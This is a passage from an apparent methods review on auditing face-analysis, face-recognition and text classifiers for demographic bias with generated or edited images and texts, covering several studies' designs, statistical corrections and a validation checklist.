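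Joo and Kärkkäinen added two safeguards. They pasted only the edited facial skin back into the original photograph, so hair, clothing and background stayed the same. They also trained the program to treat traits such as smiling and youth as separate inputs, which they could hold fixed. But they report no human ratings of the edited faces, so readers have to judge from examples how well the safeguards worked.

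For the photographs, they took 129 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and searched for them on Google Images, adding words such as "female" or "Hispanic" to get more varied results. They made more than 300,000 edited versions of the resulting 64,500 photographs. They tested the image-labelling APIs of Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, which label what a picture shows, including people's occupations.

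### How to read a slope

The number a runs from −2 to 2, with a neutral face at 0. Joo and Kärkkäinen made seven versions of each photograph for gender but only five for race, to save money. For each version, they calculated the share of photographs that received a given label and divided it by the share for the neutral version. They measured sensitivity as the slope of the straight line that best fits these ratios.

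Suppose a label appears on 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12% of the photographs across five versions. Dividing by the neutral rate of 10% gives 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The slope is 0.1, so each step adds a tenth of the neutral rate. (In the gender test, which fits seven versions into the same range, one unit of a is a step and a half.)

The table shows some of the labels whose frequency changed with gender. A negative slope means the label appeared more often on feminine faces, and a positive slope means it appeared more often on masculine ones. The last column converts each slope into a ratio between the label's rates on the two most extreme versions of the face, assuming a linear trend through the neutral rate.

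| Product (2020) | Label | Slope | Extreme versions compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | secretary | −0.273 | 3.4 times as often on the feminine face |
| Google | fashion model | −0.262 | 3.2 times |
| IBM | legal representative | −0.147 | 1.8 times |
| Google | nurse | −0.073 | 1.3 times |
| Amazon | nurse | −0.031 | 1.1 times |
| Clarifai | film director | 0.342 | 5.3 times as often on the masculine face |
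| IBM | scientist | 0.254 | 3.1 times |
| Amazon | attorney | 0.113 | 1.6 times |
| Clarifai | surgeon | 0.087 | 1.4 times |
| Google | engineer | 0.038 | 1.2 times |

Most labels moved in the direction of the stereotype, but IBM's product applied "legal representative", "gynecologist" and "workman" more often to feminine faces. Joo and Kärkkäinen suggest that the products learned these associations from the web, and note that 86% of the nurses in their own image search results were women. That is plausible, but they had no access to the products' training data.

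The products' labels changed less with race than with gender, and the published race results include no job labels from Amazon or Google. Clarifai's product used "physician", "skillful" and "beautiful" more often for faces edited to look White, and "musician" and "cheerful" more often for faces edited to look Black. IBM's product used "President of the U.S." and "first lady" more often for Black faces, probably because its training data included photographs of the Obamas.

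A slope doesn't measure how common a label is. A label that rises from 0.08% to 0.12% of photographs has the same slope as one that rises from 8% to 12%, although it affects a hundredth as many people. A rare label's neutral rate is also unreliable, and every other value is divided by that rate. IBM's "woman orator" has a race slope of −0.69. A straight line that steep would fall below zero before it reached the White end of the scale, so the label's rate must have jumped at the Black end instead of rising evenly.

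The editing program's training photographs only covered values of a between −1 and 1, so the faces it generates outside that range are more masculine or feminine than any it learned from. Customers rarely submit such faces, so a slope that depends on them overstates the effect in ordinary use.

Still, the design used real photographs of people at work and sent them to products on the market, a strength that most later studies lack. The scrubs and the hospital corridor stay in the picture, so the slope measures what the face adds. The figures describe the four products only as they were around 2020, and none of the later studies discussed below repeated the test on them.

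### Grids of matched faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted to vary several attributes at once. As in Denton and colleagues' work, each attribute has a direction in the generator's latent space, but these directions overlap. Shortening a generated face's hair, for example, also made the face more masculine.

They removed the overlap by orthogonalisation, which means making each direction perpendicular to the directions of all the other attributes. For example, in a two-dimensional latent space, the gender direction might be (1, 0) and the hair direction (0.6, 0.8). One step along the hair direction would then also move the face 0.6 of a step along the gender direction. Subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0) from the hair direction leaves (0, 0.8), which changes the hair without changing the gender score. The same arithmetic applies in the real space, which has hundreds of dimensions.

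Balakrishnan and colleagues used the adjusted directions to build grids of faces called transects. They started each grid from a random code, moved the code to a point neutral on skin tone, hair length and gender, and then stepped outwards to all eight combinations of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. They made 1,000 grids, for a total of 8,000 faces.

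Five people rated every face on each of seven attributes and on whether it looked fake. The researchers treated these ratings, rather than the attributes they had requested from the generator, as the truth. If they had requested a woman and the raters saw a man, the face counted as a man. Rating these faces and the 5,000 used to find the directions took 520,000 ratings at 1.2 cents each. *CounterFace* (2024), a later dataset of edited faces, puts the total cost at around $6,000. The raters finished in about ten hours. After discarding fake-looking and ambiguous faces, and then children and teenagers, the researchers had 5,335 images left for the main comparison.

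They trained and tested two gender classifiers, one trained on celebrity photographs and the other on a more balanced public dataset. They decided against commercial products because a company can change its product at any time, which would prevent others from repeating the experiment.

They ran both classifiers on their own copy of the parliamentary portraits from Gender Shades. Both did much worse on darker-skinned women than on anyone else, as the commercial products had in 2017. Then they ran the same classifiers on the transects. Error rates were still higher for women than for men, and higher for women with short hair than for women with longer hair. But among faces of the same gender and hair length, skin tone made no consistent difference. Error rates on the transects were similar to or higher than those on the portraits, so easier images don't explain why the effect of skin tone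 disappeared.

To separate the attributes further, Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of an error from all the rated attributes together. Gender, hair length, age, facial hair and make-up all had significant effects, while skin tone had a negligible effect.

They attribute the conflict to the shortage of short-haired, lighter-skinned women among the parliamentarians. A classifier that mistakes short-haired women for men will therefore make more of its errors on darker-skinned women in those portraits. This explanation is convincing for these two classifiers, because they stayed the same and only the test images changed. It is only a reasonable guess for the products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which were not tested on the transects.

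The finding of no effect also has weaknesses, some of which the researchers point out. When their method turned dark-skinned men into women, it tended to add earrings. A classifier could use the earrings to recognise dark-skinned women, which would hide a real disadvantage. Nobody had rated the faces for earrings, so the regression could not correct for them. The method also tended to give men beards when it lengthened their hair, which may be why long hair did not seem to cause errors for men. The grids vary skin tone while holding the rest of the face constant, so they cannot rule out that the classifiers make more errors on facial features that are more common in some populations.

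### Pairs of faces

Many commercial face products check whether two photographs show the same person, rather than describing a face. They can wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false non-match). Generated faces are hard to use in testing these products, because the faces don't belong to real people and so have no true identity to compare the results with.

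Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, had people judge whether pairs of generated faces showed the same person. They generated six versions of each of 100 random starting faces, with one man and one woman for each of three apparent races (White, Black and East Asian). They treated each of these 600 faces as a separate person and varied its pose, lighting, age and expression, one at a time. They then paired each original face with its own variants and with those of three other people of the same race and gender. This gave 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people.

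Nine people judged each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest judgements, averaged the other five, and used a cut-off to turn the average into a label. They collected 555,000 annotations, including the ratings of single images.

The total of 12,000 pairs is inflated. Each person has 17 images, so the original can form only 16 pairs with the others, or 9,600 pairs in all. The total would be 12,000 if each of the four series of variants also paired the original with itself. Any system would match those pairs, which would artificially lower the false non-match rates. But the effect is about the same for every group, so the groups can still be compared.

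Liang and colleagues tested three public research models, and all three made the fewest errors on White faces. The other differences depended on the model and on which attribute was changed. When the pose changed, one model did markedly worse on Black women. When the age changed, all three did worst on Black men. Changes in lighting affected the groups fairly evenly, except that one model did worse on Black and East Asian women.

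Race therefore mattered here, although skin tone had not mattered in the transects. The findings are compatible because Liang and colleagues changed the whole racial appearance of a face and tested a different task. They found the directions for race and gender by having an existing classifier label 100,000 generated faces. Any bias in that classifier could have shaped the edits, a risk that Balakrishnan and colleagues had avoided. Liang and colleagues did have people check the results afterwards.

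They concede that their raters may have come from only a few parts of the world, and people tend to be better at telling apart faces from their own group. The raters' judgements did not differ noticeably between groups, but this would also happen if they missed the same subtle differences in every group. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) later reused the faces to study how a model trained on images and text judges people by their looks.

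Reaj, Fahad and colleagues (2025), in *GANDiff-FR*, used a GAN to create faces and a diffusion model to change their pose, lighting or expression. They made 10,000 images, with 200 people in each of five ethnic groups and ten variants of each person. They can show that side lighting hurts one group more than another, but they cannot isolate the effect of race itself because, unlike Liang and colleagues, they did not turn one face into versions of different races.

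They tested three research models and report that the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 6.3 percentage points with the oldest, ArcFace, to 2.5 with AdaFace. Their results by group don't match these figures. ArcFace recognised matching pairs 98.2% of the time for White faces and 93.8% for South Asian faces, a gap of 4.4 points. For AdaFace, the rates were 98.5% and 97.2%, a gap of 1.3 points. AdaFace has the smaller gap in both sets of figures, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

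The paper also attributes 42% of the remaining bias to lighting, without explaining how the researchers estimated this share or how uncertain it is. It cites a detector's 98.2% accuracy at telling the generated faces from real ones as evidence that the generated faces are realistic, but such high accuracy suggests the opposite. Until someone clears up these points, Liang and colleagues' older dataset is the safer one to build on.

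In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026), of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, generated 4,991 people from 18 ancestry groups and tested a commercial system used in forensic work along with seven open ones. With passport-style photographs, results hardly differed between groups. With simulated security camera images and video, all the systems falsely matched South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces two to three times as often as average, and European faces almost never.

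Geradts created separate people for each group instead of editing the same ones, which showed that the generator itself can bias a face-matching test. One generator made West African faces so alike that Geradts had to discard 70% of them as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. Similar faces are easier to confuse, so some of the measured bias comes from the generator. With a different generator, the differences between groups in the strength of the evidence were about half as large, though in the same direction. Liang and colleagues used only one generator, so their results may have the same problem.

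Among these researchers, only Geradts and the team of Joo and Kärkkäinen tested commercial products. Denton, Dash, Balakrishnan, Liang, Reaj and their respective colleagues tested research models. The work on research models shows that the methods are feasible and indicates what kinds of flaws to look for, but it is not evidence against any company.

### No effect of skin tone, but unequal error rates

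Suppose a gender classifier misclassifies 2% of long-haired women and 20% of short-haired women, whatever their skin tone. An auditor who changes only the skin tone of a face will find no effect. But suppose also that 5% of the lighter-skinned women who use the product have short hair, compared with 60% of the darker-skinned women. The error rate for lighter-skinned women is then 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. For darker-skinned women it is 0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 20% = 12.8%, more than four times as high. Both findings are correct, and learning that hair length causes the errors does not help the darker-skinned women whom the product keeps misclassifying.

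*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of split in research classifiers. The researchers used a diffusion model to change the apparent sex of people in two public photo collections. Human checkers rejected most of the edits, leaving 230 usable pairs from one collection and 144 from the other. The researchers then compared an ordinary classifier with one trained to give the same answer to a photo and its edited copy.

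| Task | Training | Answers that changed with apparent sex (%) | Largest gap between the sexes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | ordinary | 10.3 | 47.1 |
| Blond hair | matched pairs | 2.5 | 51.0 |
| Smiling | ordinary | 18.1 | 7.7 |
| Smiling | matched pairs | 9.2 | 8.7 |

The last column shows the largest difference between men and women with the same true label, such as those who really are blond, in how often the classifier gave a particular answer. Training on matched pairs made the classifiers much less sensitive to the edit, but the gaps between men and women grew slightly. With 230 pairs, 2.5% is only about six changed answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap of about 50 points is not in doubt.

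Jung and colleagues trace the split to traits that correlate with sex in photographs but aren't caused by the features they edited. Hair length is their main example. A classifier can ignore beards and jawlines, pass the counterfactual test, and still treat men and women differently because it relies on hair length. They prove that a counterfactually fair classifier's sensitivity to such traits sets an upper bound on the gap between groups. When they trained a classifier to rely less on these traits, both measures improved.

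The weight a finding of no effect deserves therefore depends on which traits the auditor held fixed. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that a regression gives the full effect of an attribute only if it leaves out traits which that attribute influences, because these would "explain away" part of the effect. If hairstyles differ between groups partly because hair texture does, holding hair length fixed leaves out some of the reason a product may work badly for darker-skinned women. An auditor should hold hair fixed to test whether the classifier responds to skin tone itself, but not to test whether the product serves darker-skinned women as well as others.

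A company deciding whether to buy a face analyser needs error rates for people like its own customers, which edited faces cannot provide. The developer needs to know what to fix. The results on the parliamentary portraits suggest adding photographs of darker-skinned women to the training data, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues, based on the transects, recommended adding more short-haired women and long-haired men of every race, as well as more children and teenagers. In the invented example, lowering the error rate for short-haired women to 2% would close the gap.

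An auditor can also combine the two kinds of evidence to predict how a product will perform in a new population. If 30% of the darker-skinned women in another country have short hair, the invented classifier should misclassify 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 20% = 7.4% of them. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe the effects they measure as properties of the algorithm that hold for any population. That claim is too strong, because in their own results hair length mattered for women but not for men, so its average effect depends on the proportion of women in the test. Predicting the error rate in a new population requires a separate error rate for each combination of attributes and the share of people there who have each combination.

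## Checking that generated inputs measure what they should

The results of an audit that uses generated images depend on whether those images are what the auditor asked for. Four faults can distort the results: an image may not match its label, an edit may change several attributes at once, the images may look unlike anything customers submit, and the generator may be unable to make some kinds of people. Most of these faults can make a classifier look worse than it is, and some can make it look better. Auditors can test for each fault, though some of the tests need real photographs.

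### Wrong labels

Label fidelity is how often a generated input has the attributes the auditor asked for. When McDuff and colleagues had five people judge each of 400 generated faces, the majority saw a different gender from the one requested in seven cases, or 1.75%. The 95% interval for this rate is about 0.9% to 3.6%.

That seems low until one compares it with the result for SightEngine, whose product appeared to get the gender wrong on only 2.84% of faces. Some of those faces may have had the wrong label and the right answer. Let e be the product's true error rate and m the share of wrong labels. An image counts as an error if the label is right and the product wrong, or if the label is wrong and the product right. (If both are wrong, they agree, and the image counts as correct.) If the two kinds of mistake are independent of each other, then

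observed error = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)m,

and therefore

e = (observed error − m) / (1 − 2m).

For SightEngine this gives (2.84% − 1.75%) / 0.965, or about 1.1%. Roughly three in five of its apparent errors would then be due to the generator. If the share of wrong labels was 0.9%, the true error rate was about 2.0%. If the share was 2.84% or more, which the interval allows, there is no evidence that the product made any errors. SightEngine's apparent error rate of 2.84% is also uncertain, since it corresponds to only about 11 faces in 400. IBM's result is much more robust. Its apparent error rate falls from 8.26% to 6.7%, and would still be about 5% with the highest plausible share of wrong labels.

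The independence assumption fails if some faces are simply hard to read. A face that came out androgynous is more likely to have a doubtful label and also more likely to confuse the product. If the product errs on a share d of the mislabelled faces, its true error rate is

observed error − m + 2dm.

If d is close to zero, this gives the 1.1% from before. If the product gets half of those faces wrong, the two corrections cancel and the original 2.84% is right. If it gets all of them wrong, the true rate is 4.6%. The correction can therefore raise or lower the rate, and the only way to find out which is to look at the individual faces.

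SightEngine made no gender errors on faces requested as women, and IBM made almost none. If some of those faces had looked like men, an accurate product would have classified them as men, and the researchers would have counted errors. The seven mislabelled faces were therefore probably requested as men but looked like women. If all seven were, 3.5% of the men had wrong labels, and correcting for this lowers SightEngine's error rate for men from 5.14% to about 1.8%, but IBM's only from 15.8% to 13%.

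The correction also assumes that the checked faces resemble the ones in the audit. McDuff and colleagues checked equal numbers from each group, but their audit images may have come from a search that favoured groups with many errors. Such a search would also have favoured images with wrong labels. The judges did not label race, so the columns for race rely on unchecked labels. The face detection results are more reliable, because the judges could identify a face in every image. Wrong labels therefore cannot explain why IBM's product missed so many Black faces.

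### Why failure searches collect bad labels

A search that alters individual images makes the label problem much worse. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, started from generated images that a classifier labeled correctly. Their program made small random changes to an image's latent code, kept the versions that most reduced the classifier's score for the correct label relative to the other labels, and repeated this until the classifier mislabeled the image. Two people then judged each resulting image. The table shows the results for a diffusion model with the smaller of two step sizes.

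| Task | "Failures" found | Recognisable to people | Recognisable, original label still right | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 71 | 70 | 65 | 92% |
| Teddy bear | 86 | 79 | 39 | 45% |
| Small photos of ten kinds of object | 78 | 47 | 29 | 37% |
| House numbers | 66 | 26 | 15 | 23% |
| Handwritten digits | 44 | 20 | 6 | 14% |

In four of the five tasks, people confirmed fewer than half of the supposed failures. The confirmed share is somewhat too low, because images on which the two judges disagreed count as unconfirmed. Even so, a realistic image may not show the intended object. In the teddy bear row, over 90% of the images showed something recognisable, but only about half of those still showed a teddy bear.

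The confirmed share was lowest for handwritten digits, where the classifier was most accurate (over 99%), and highest for the pizza images, where it was among the least accurate (75%). The formula above predicts this pattern, though the tasks differ in other ways too. When a classifier makes few real errors, wrong labels account for more of the apparent ones. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites an experiment by Riccio and Tonella in which failure-causing inputs were also more likely to be invalid when the system under test was better. Searches for failures therefore become less trustworthy as commercial products improve.

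People should look at every failure before the auditor reports it. This takes little work, and for SightEngine it would have meant looking at about 11 faces. They should also check a random sample of the images that the product seemed to get right, because a wrong label can hide a real error. Software cannot yet do this checking. Maryam and colleagues decided against automated validators because these only check whether an image resembles the training data, not whether its label is still correct.

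### Attributes that change together

An image can have the right label and still be a bad test if the edit changed something else, as happened with the GAN that Balakrishnan and colleagues used. Diffusion models have the same weakness. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) find the noise pattern that would produce a photograph given its recorded attributes, change one attribute, and generate the image again from the same noise. In early experiments, changing whether a person smiled sometimes also removed their hair or glasses.

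The cause is the training data. A generator learns what photographs with a given label tend to look like, and its training doesn't separate the label from features that usually accompany it. If unsmiling people in the photographs are more often bald, the edit that removes a smile also removes hair. Such edits are most likely to mislead an auditor when the classifier learned from similar photographs, because it may then rely on the features that the edit changes by accident.

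Rasal and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the generator four more attributes (male, bald, wearing lipstick and wearing a hat) and holding them fixed during the edit. This helps only with attributes that someone has thought of and labelled.

They also report three tests that an auditor can borrow:

- **Composition:** run the editing process without changing any attribute, and measure how far the result differs from the original.
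- **Reversibility:** change an attribute, change it back, and compare the result with the original.
- **Effectiveness:** use a separate classifier to check that the requested change really happened.

Tests of whether an edit can be reversed and whether it made the requested change have to be read together. On handwritten digits, an earlier method called DiffSCM was the best at restoring the original after a change and a change back, because it barely edited the images. The checking classifier identified only 17% of its edited digits as the requested digit.

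Strengthening an edit can make it more effective but less faithful to the original face. In diffusion models, a setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the requested attributes shape the image. In one version of the method, raising it to 3 increased the effectiveness score for smiles from 95.7 to 99.6 out of 100, but the error in reproducing an unedited face rose nearly sixfold. An auditor has to set the guidance scale before seeing the audit's results, because a setting chosen afterwards could produce the desired effect.

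None of the three tests directly detects unwanted changes that accompany the intended one. To detect these, people need to rate the other visible attributes before and after the edit. Suppose an edit meant to change only a smile also removes glasses in 5% of the pairs, and a classifier changes its answer in 60% of those cases because of the glasses. This alone produces an apparent smile effect of three percentage points. The auditor can discard the affected pairs, as long as this does not remove far more pairs from one group than from another.

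### Unrealistic inputs

The realism gap, the difference between a classifier's behaviour on generated inputs and on real ones, can be very large. Smutny and Jones (2025), in *The Effects of using created Synthetic images in Computer Vision training*, tested two standard classifiers on real and artificial pictures of cats and dogs. A picture counted as recognised if any suitable cat or dog category was among the classifier's top three predictions.

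| Classifier | Real pictures recognised | Artificial pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 83.4% | 14.7% |
| MobileNetV3-small | 88.3% | 15.3% |

An auditor with only the artificial pictures would have concluded that both classifiers were nearly useless. The classifiers often misclassified the cats as household objects such as chests, umbrellas and curtains. Smutny and Jones rendered these pictures with a video game engine, not a generative model, using 13 cat models and 10 dog models that were all fairly crude. The result shows that an unrealistic test set can mislead an auditor, but it is weak evidence of how large the gap would be with a modern image generator.

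A realism gap can also make a finding of no bias hard to interpret. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert, 2026) tested whether skin tone affects models that name the action in a video. The researchers rendered 8,400 clips of simulated people performing 20 actions, with seven skin textures for each movement. They avoided generative video models because artefacts could have differed between the versions.

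Two of the five models did little better than guessing on these clips, so the researchers dropped them. The other three sometimes changed their answers when only the skin tone changed, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found almost no significant differences between pairs of skin tones. Băltărețu and colleagues say that the models may have no bias towards particular skin tones, or that the clips may be too unrealistic to reveal one. They also did not test an irrelevant change, such as a different shirt colour, so their results cannot show whether the models react to skin tone or to any small change in the picture.

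The more recent *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) attempts to score realism automatically. Six programs added fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 driving photographs taken on clear days, and three AI models judged whether each result looked convincing and kept the rest of the scene intact. The models accepted 94.8% of the pictures from the best generative editor, Alibaba's Qwen, but only 26.3% of those from the best conventional image-processing library. They accepted only 93.3% of real photographs taken in rain and 91.7% of those taken in snow, so 100% is not a sensible target for generated images.

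The judges disagreed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 99.4% of the real photographs but only 43.8% of the edited ones, while the other two judges accepted more than 70% of the edited ones. Gemini may have noticed flaws that the others missed. The judges accepted nearly all of the best night-time edits, but a second measure, which compares pictures by their numerical representations in another model, put even these far from real night photographs. Ruck and colleagues trust their scores for ranking editors but not as absolute measures of realism, and they did not compare the scores with human judgements. Their caution is justified. An auditor could use the scores to choose an editor, but the scores do not show how any classifier would behave on the edited pictures.

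Other measures of similarity have the same limitation. *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve of them across 21 versions of artificial datasets to find which best predicts how well a model trained on artificial images performs on real ones. The best measure had a correlation of 0.585 with performance, and the most informative measure varied with the kind of difference between the images. The study concerns training data, and the link could be stronger or weaker for audits, but the study gives no reason to accept a similarity score as proof that an audit's results hold for real inputs.

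### What counts as evidence of transfer

Auditors can check generated inputs directly by running the same version of the classifier on real and generated inputs with the same attributes and comparing the results for each group. The real set can be much smaller than the generated one. Sony's photographs of consenting volunteers could serve as the real set in some face audits. But if the auditor also used the real photographs to tune the generator, agreement between the two sets is only weak evidence that the generated inputs measure what they should.

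To measure an error rate, generated inputs must produce the same rate as real ones, but to compare groups, they only need to produce the same difference between groups. Suppose a classifier misjudges 5% of real faces in each of two groups. A generator that adds four points to both error rates doesn't affect the comparison, but one that adds four points to only one group's rate, perhaps because it draws that group's faces less well, produces a difference that doesn't exist on real faces. A small gap between real and generated error rates, averaged across groups, therefore doesn't guarantee that the comparison is accurate.

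A claim about the effect of one attribute is harder to check, because real photographs seldom come in pairs that differ only in that attribute, but the auditor can still test the claim's predictions on real photographs. If results on edited faces suggest that short hair causes errors for women, the classifier should also do worse on real women with short hair than on otherwise similar women with long hair. For a single striking failure, the auditor can look for real photographs with the same features and see whether the classifier fails on those too.

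Reaj and colleagues made one of the more direct attempts to show that results on generated faces transfer to real ones. They compared results on their generated GANDiff-FR faces with results on three collections of real photographs. The differences between groups on generated and real faces had correlations of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.92. Performance on the two kinds of faces differed by 2.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

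These correlations are encouraging but fall short of the standard above. Reaj and colleagues do not state how many data points each correlation is based on. They tested three models on five groups, so there may have been as few as five points or as many as 15. With five, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.99, which includes zero. With 15 independent points, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 0.95, but results from the same model or the same group are not independent.

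A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences. If the gaps between groups were three times as large on real faces, the correlation could still be perfect. The realism gap of 2.8 to 4.1 points is about as large as the group differences the study was designed to measure. Unless the realism gap is nearly the same for every group, it could create or hide differences of that size. The three models kept the same fairness ranking on the real collections, which is weak evidence because two random rankings of three models agree one time in six.

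The human check adds little evidence that the generated faces are realistic. The paper cites a figure of 89%, but this measures how often the reviewers agreed with one another, and they could agree that a face looks fake. A table would answer most of these objections if it gave each group's error rate on real and generated faces, with the number of people and a confidence interval for each rate.

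### People the generator cannot make

A generator may produce realistic, correctly labelled images and still leave out some groups of people. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, describe an evaluation of face recognition that one of them had worked on. The evaluators requested faces of random race from Synthesis AI's commercial software. Most of the resulting faces were white, and the software lacked variants for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women, although the set looked diverse at first glance and had equal numbers of men and women.

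A large number of generated images can hide how few people they are based on. Microsoft's FaceSynthetics dataset contains 100,000 computer-made faces, but Whitney and Norman point out that they derive from scans of 511 real people, only 30 of them Black men, with even fewer from several other groups. If a classifier treats all versions of one scan alike, a measured error rate of 10% for Black men has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, however many versions the auditor generates. In practice, changes of hair, expression and clothing add some variety, so the true margin lies between this figure and the tiny one calculated by treating every image as independent.

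GANs trained on photographs are similarly limited. They can blend the faces in those photographs in new ways, but there is little reason to expect them to produce features that the photographs lack. McDuff and colleagues trained their GAN on 2,500 photographs of South Asian women, but these showed only 96 people. Of their 5,000 South Asian photographs, about seven in eight came from India and just 18 came from Sri Lanka.

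An auditor can look for such gaps by comparing how varied the generated faces are within each group, for example by counting near-duplicates, as Geradts did. The auditor can also compare how often a quality filter rejects faces from each group. If it rejects many more from one group, the faces that remain may be that group's most conventional ones, which may be unusually easy to classify.

Whitney and Norman use the term "diversity-washing" for adding synthetic data that only superficially answers criticism of a dataset's make-up. They argue that the diversity of real faces often comes from cultural practices, which a menu of skin tones and hairstyles does not capture. They worry that a company could use an apparently balanced test to make a harmful face recognition product look legitimate.

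A generator's narrow range mainly undermines favourable results. A classifier that fails on realistic, correctly labelled faces of Black women has a flaw, even if the generator produces only a narrow range of such faces. If the classifier passes, the result applies only to that range. A company that advertises a test on 100,000 balanced faces should therefore say how many real people the faces derive from and who is missing.

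### Can race or gender be changed alone?

Some philosophers and legal scholars object to the idea of changing a person's race or gender while holding everything else fixed. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies this objection to causal diagrams, in which arrows connect causes to effects. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that you can change one causal link without disturbing the others.

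The main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. Within departments, the gap disappeared. A standard diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another path through the choice of department. To find the "direct" effect, an analyst holds the department fixed and switches the applicant's sex.

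Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this treats sex as a trait that exists on its own and then causes social consequences. In their view, many of those supposed consequences are part of what sex is as a social status. If expectations about which subjects suit women are part of what it means to be a woman in a society, an analyst who removes them is no longer studying sex in the sense that matters for discrimination. They think most interpretations of classic audit studies, in which testers differ only in race or sex, make the same mistake.

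Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, imagine a woman called Nora whose loan application fails, and consider the claim that she would have received the loan had she not been Latina. Assessing this claim requires deciding which imaginary Nora is similar enough to the real one. One version might keep her income and address, while another might change both because her family's history would have been different. The two can give opposite answers. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that social categories often do not allow this kind of manipulation, and ask researchers to state what they vary and what they hold fixed.

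An auditor can reply that the test compares a face analyser's responses to two existing images, so it does not require an imaginary person. Whether the responses differ is a factual question, and so is whether people perceive the two faces as belonging to different groups. The audit measures the response to perceived cues, such as a darker skin tone or a narrower jaw, so the auditor needs no theory of what race or gender is.

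This reply works, but it narrows what the auditor can claim. A well-made pair of images can show that the product labels a particular face a nurse more often when the jaw is narrower. To conclude that the product discriminates against women, the auditor also needs evidence about how the cue relates to women's treatment and how often it occurs among the product's users. The choice of cues is also a social judgement, which is partly why Denton and colleagues declined to edit gender.

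The objection therefore matters in practice even to an auditor who rejects its philosophy. Hairstyle, for instance, may be part of how people recognise a group, so an auditor learns more by testing several sets of cues, some with hairstyle and some without, than by searching for one pure "effect of race".

### A validation checklist

1. Before testing, write down the claim, the cue that will change, the attributes that will stay fixed and the population that the result is meant to describe.
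2. Ask several people who do not know the requested attributes to label a random sample from every group. Report label fidelity for each group with an interval. Finding no wrong labels among 300 images puts the rate below about 1%.
3. Have people inspect every apparent failure, along with a random sample of apparent successes.
4. For edited pairs, run the editor once without a change, confirm that the requested change appears, and compare the other visible attributes before and after.
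5. Run the same classifier on real inputs with matching attributes, and compare the results for each group.
6. For each group, count the real people behind the generator's training data, the near-duplicates among its images and the images that the filters rejected.
7. Repeat the main test with a second generator, and treat any result that disappears as unproven.
8. Publish the inputs, their labels and the reasons for rejecting images, so that others can repeat the checks.

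## Generated text for auditing moderation filters and hiring tools

An auditor can change one word of a text and leave the rest unchanged, which is much harder to do with one feature in a photo of a face. But changing one word can change what a sentence means, and then the correct answer may change too. Among text classifiers, auditors have tested moderation filters and hiring tools most in this way.

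### Templates, word swaps and language models

A template is a sentence with a gap, such as "My neighbour is ___", which a program fills with "gay", "straight", "Muslim" and so on. The auditor controls every word, and a sentence this plain has the same correct label whichever group it names. But few people write like this, and a set of templates covers only the phrases and groups that somebody thought to include.

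A word swap keeps a real sentence and replaces only the group it mentions. The style stays natural, but the meaning can change. For example, "Muslims fast during Ramadan" becomes false if "Christians" replaces "Muslims". Swapping the target of a stereotype can turn an insult into nonsense, so the auditor has to check the label again. In many languages, changing a person's gender also requires changing adjectives and job titles. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, therefore had a language model make opposite-gender "twins" of 669 freelancer profiles in five languages. The model was meant to change only the gendered words.

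Letting a language model write the whole text gives the most variety and the least control. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) learned this in *Prioritize, Don't Decide* when they tested their own product, which suggests the order in which a hiring committee should read CVs. They had a model write 300 academic CVs at four levels of suitability, and it wrote longer CVs for stronger candidates. The shortest of the 75 best CVs had 5,263 characters and the longest of the others had 5,243, so a program that only counted characters could identify the top group without error.

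The researchers had checked the CVs for near-duplicates, but that check could not reveal this flaw. They then generated a new set with a limit of 700 to 800 words. The correlation between length and suitability fell from 0.86 to 0.40, but counting how often a CV mentioned the journals and conferences named in the job advertisement now ranked the candidates almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.93. They advise sorting generated texts by a few simple features like these before trusting the texts. Such patterns could do more damage in a bias audit, because if a model wrote slightly longer CVs for men, a screener that rewards length would appear to favour men.

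Generated text is also more uniform than real text. Jouanneau and colleagues at Malt, a freelancing platform, compared their generated profiles with an equal number of real ones. The generated profiles were longer but used about 22,000 different words, compared with 33,000 in the real ones.

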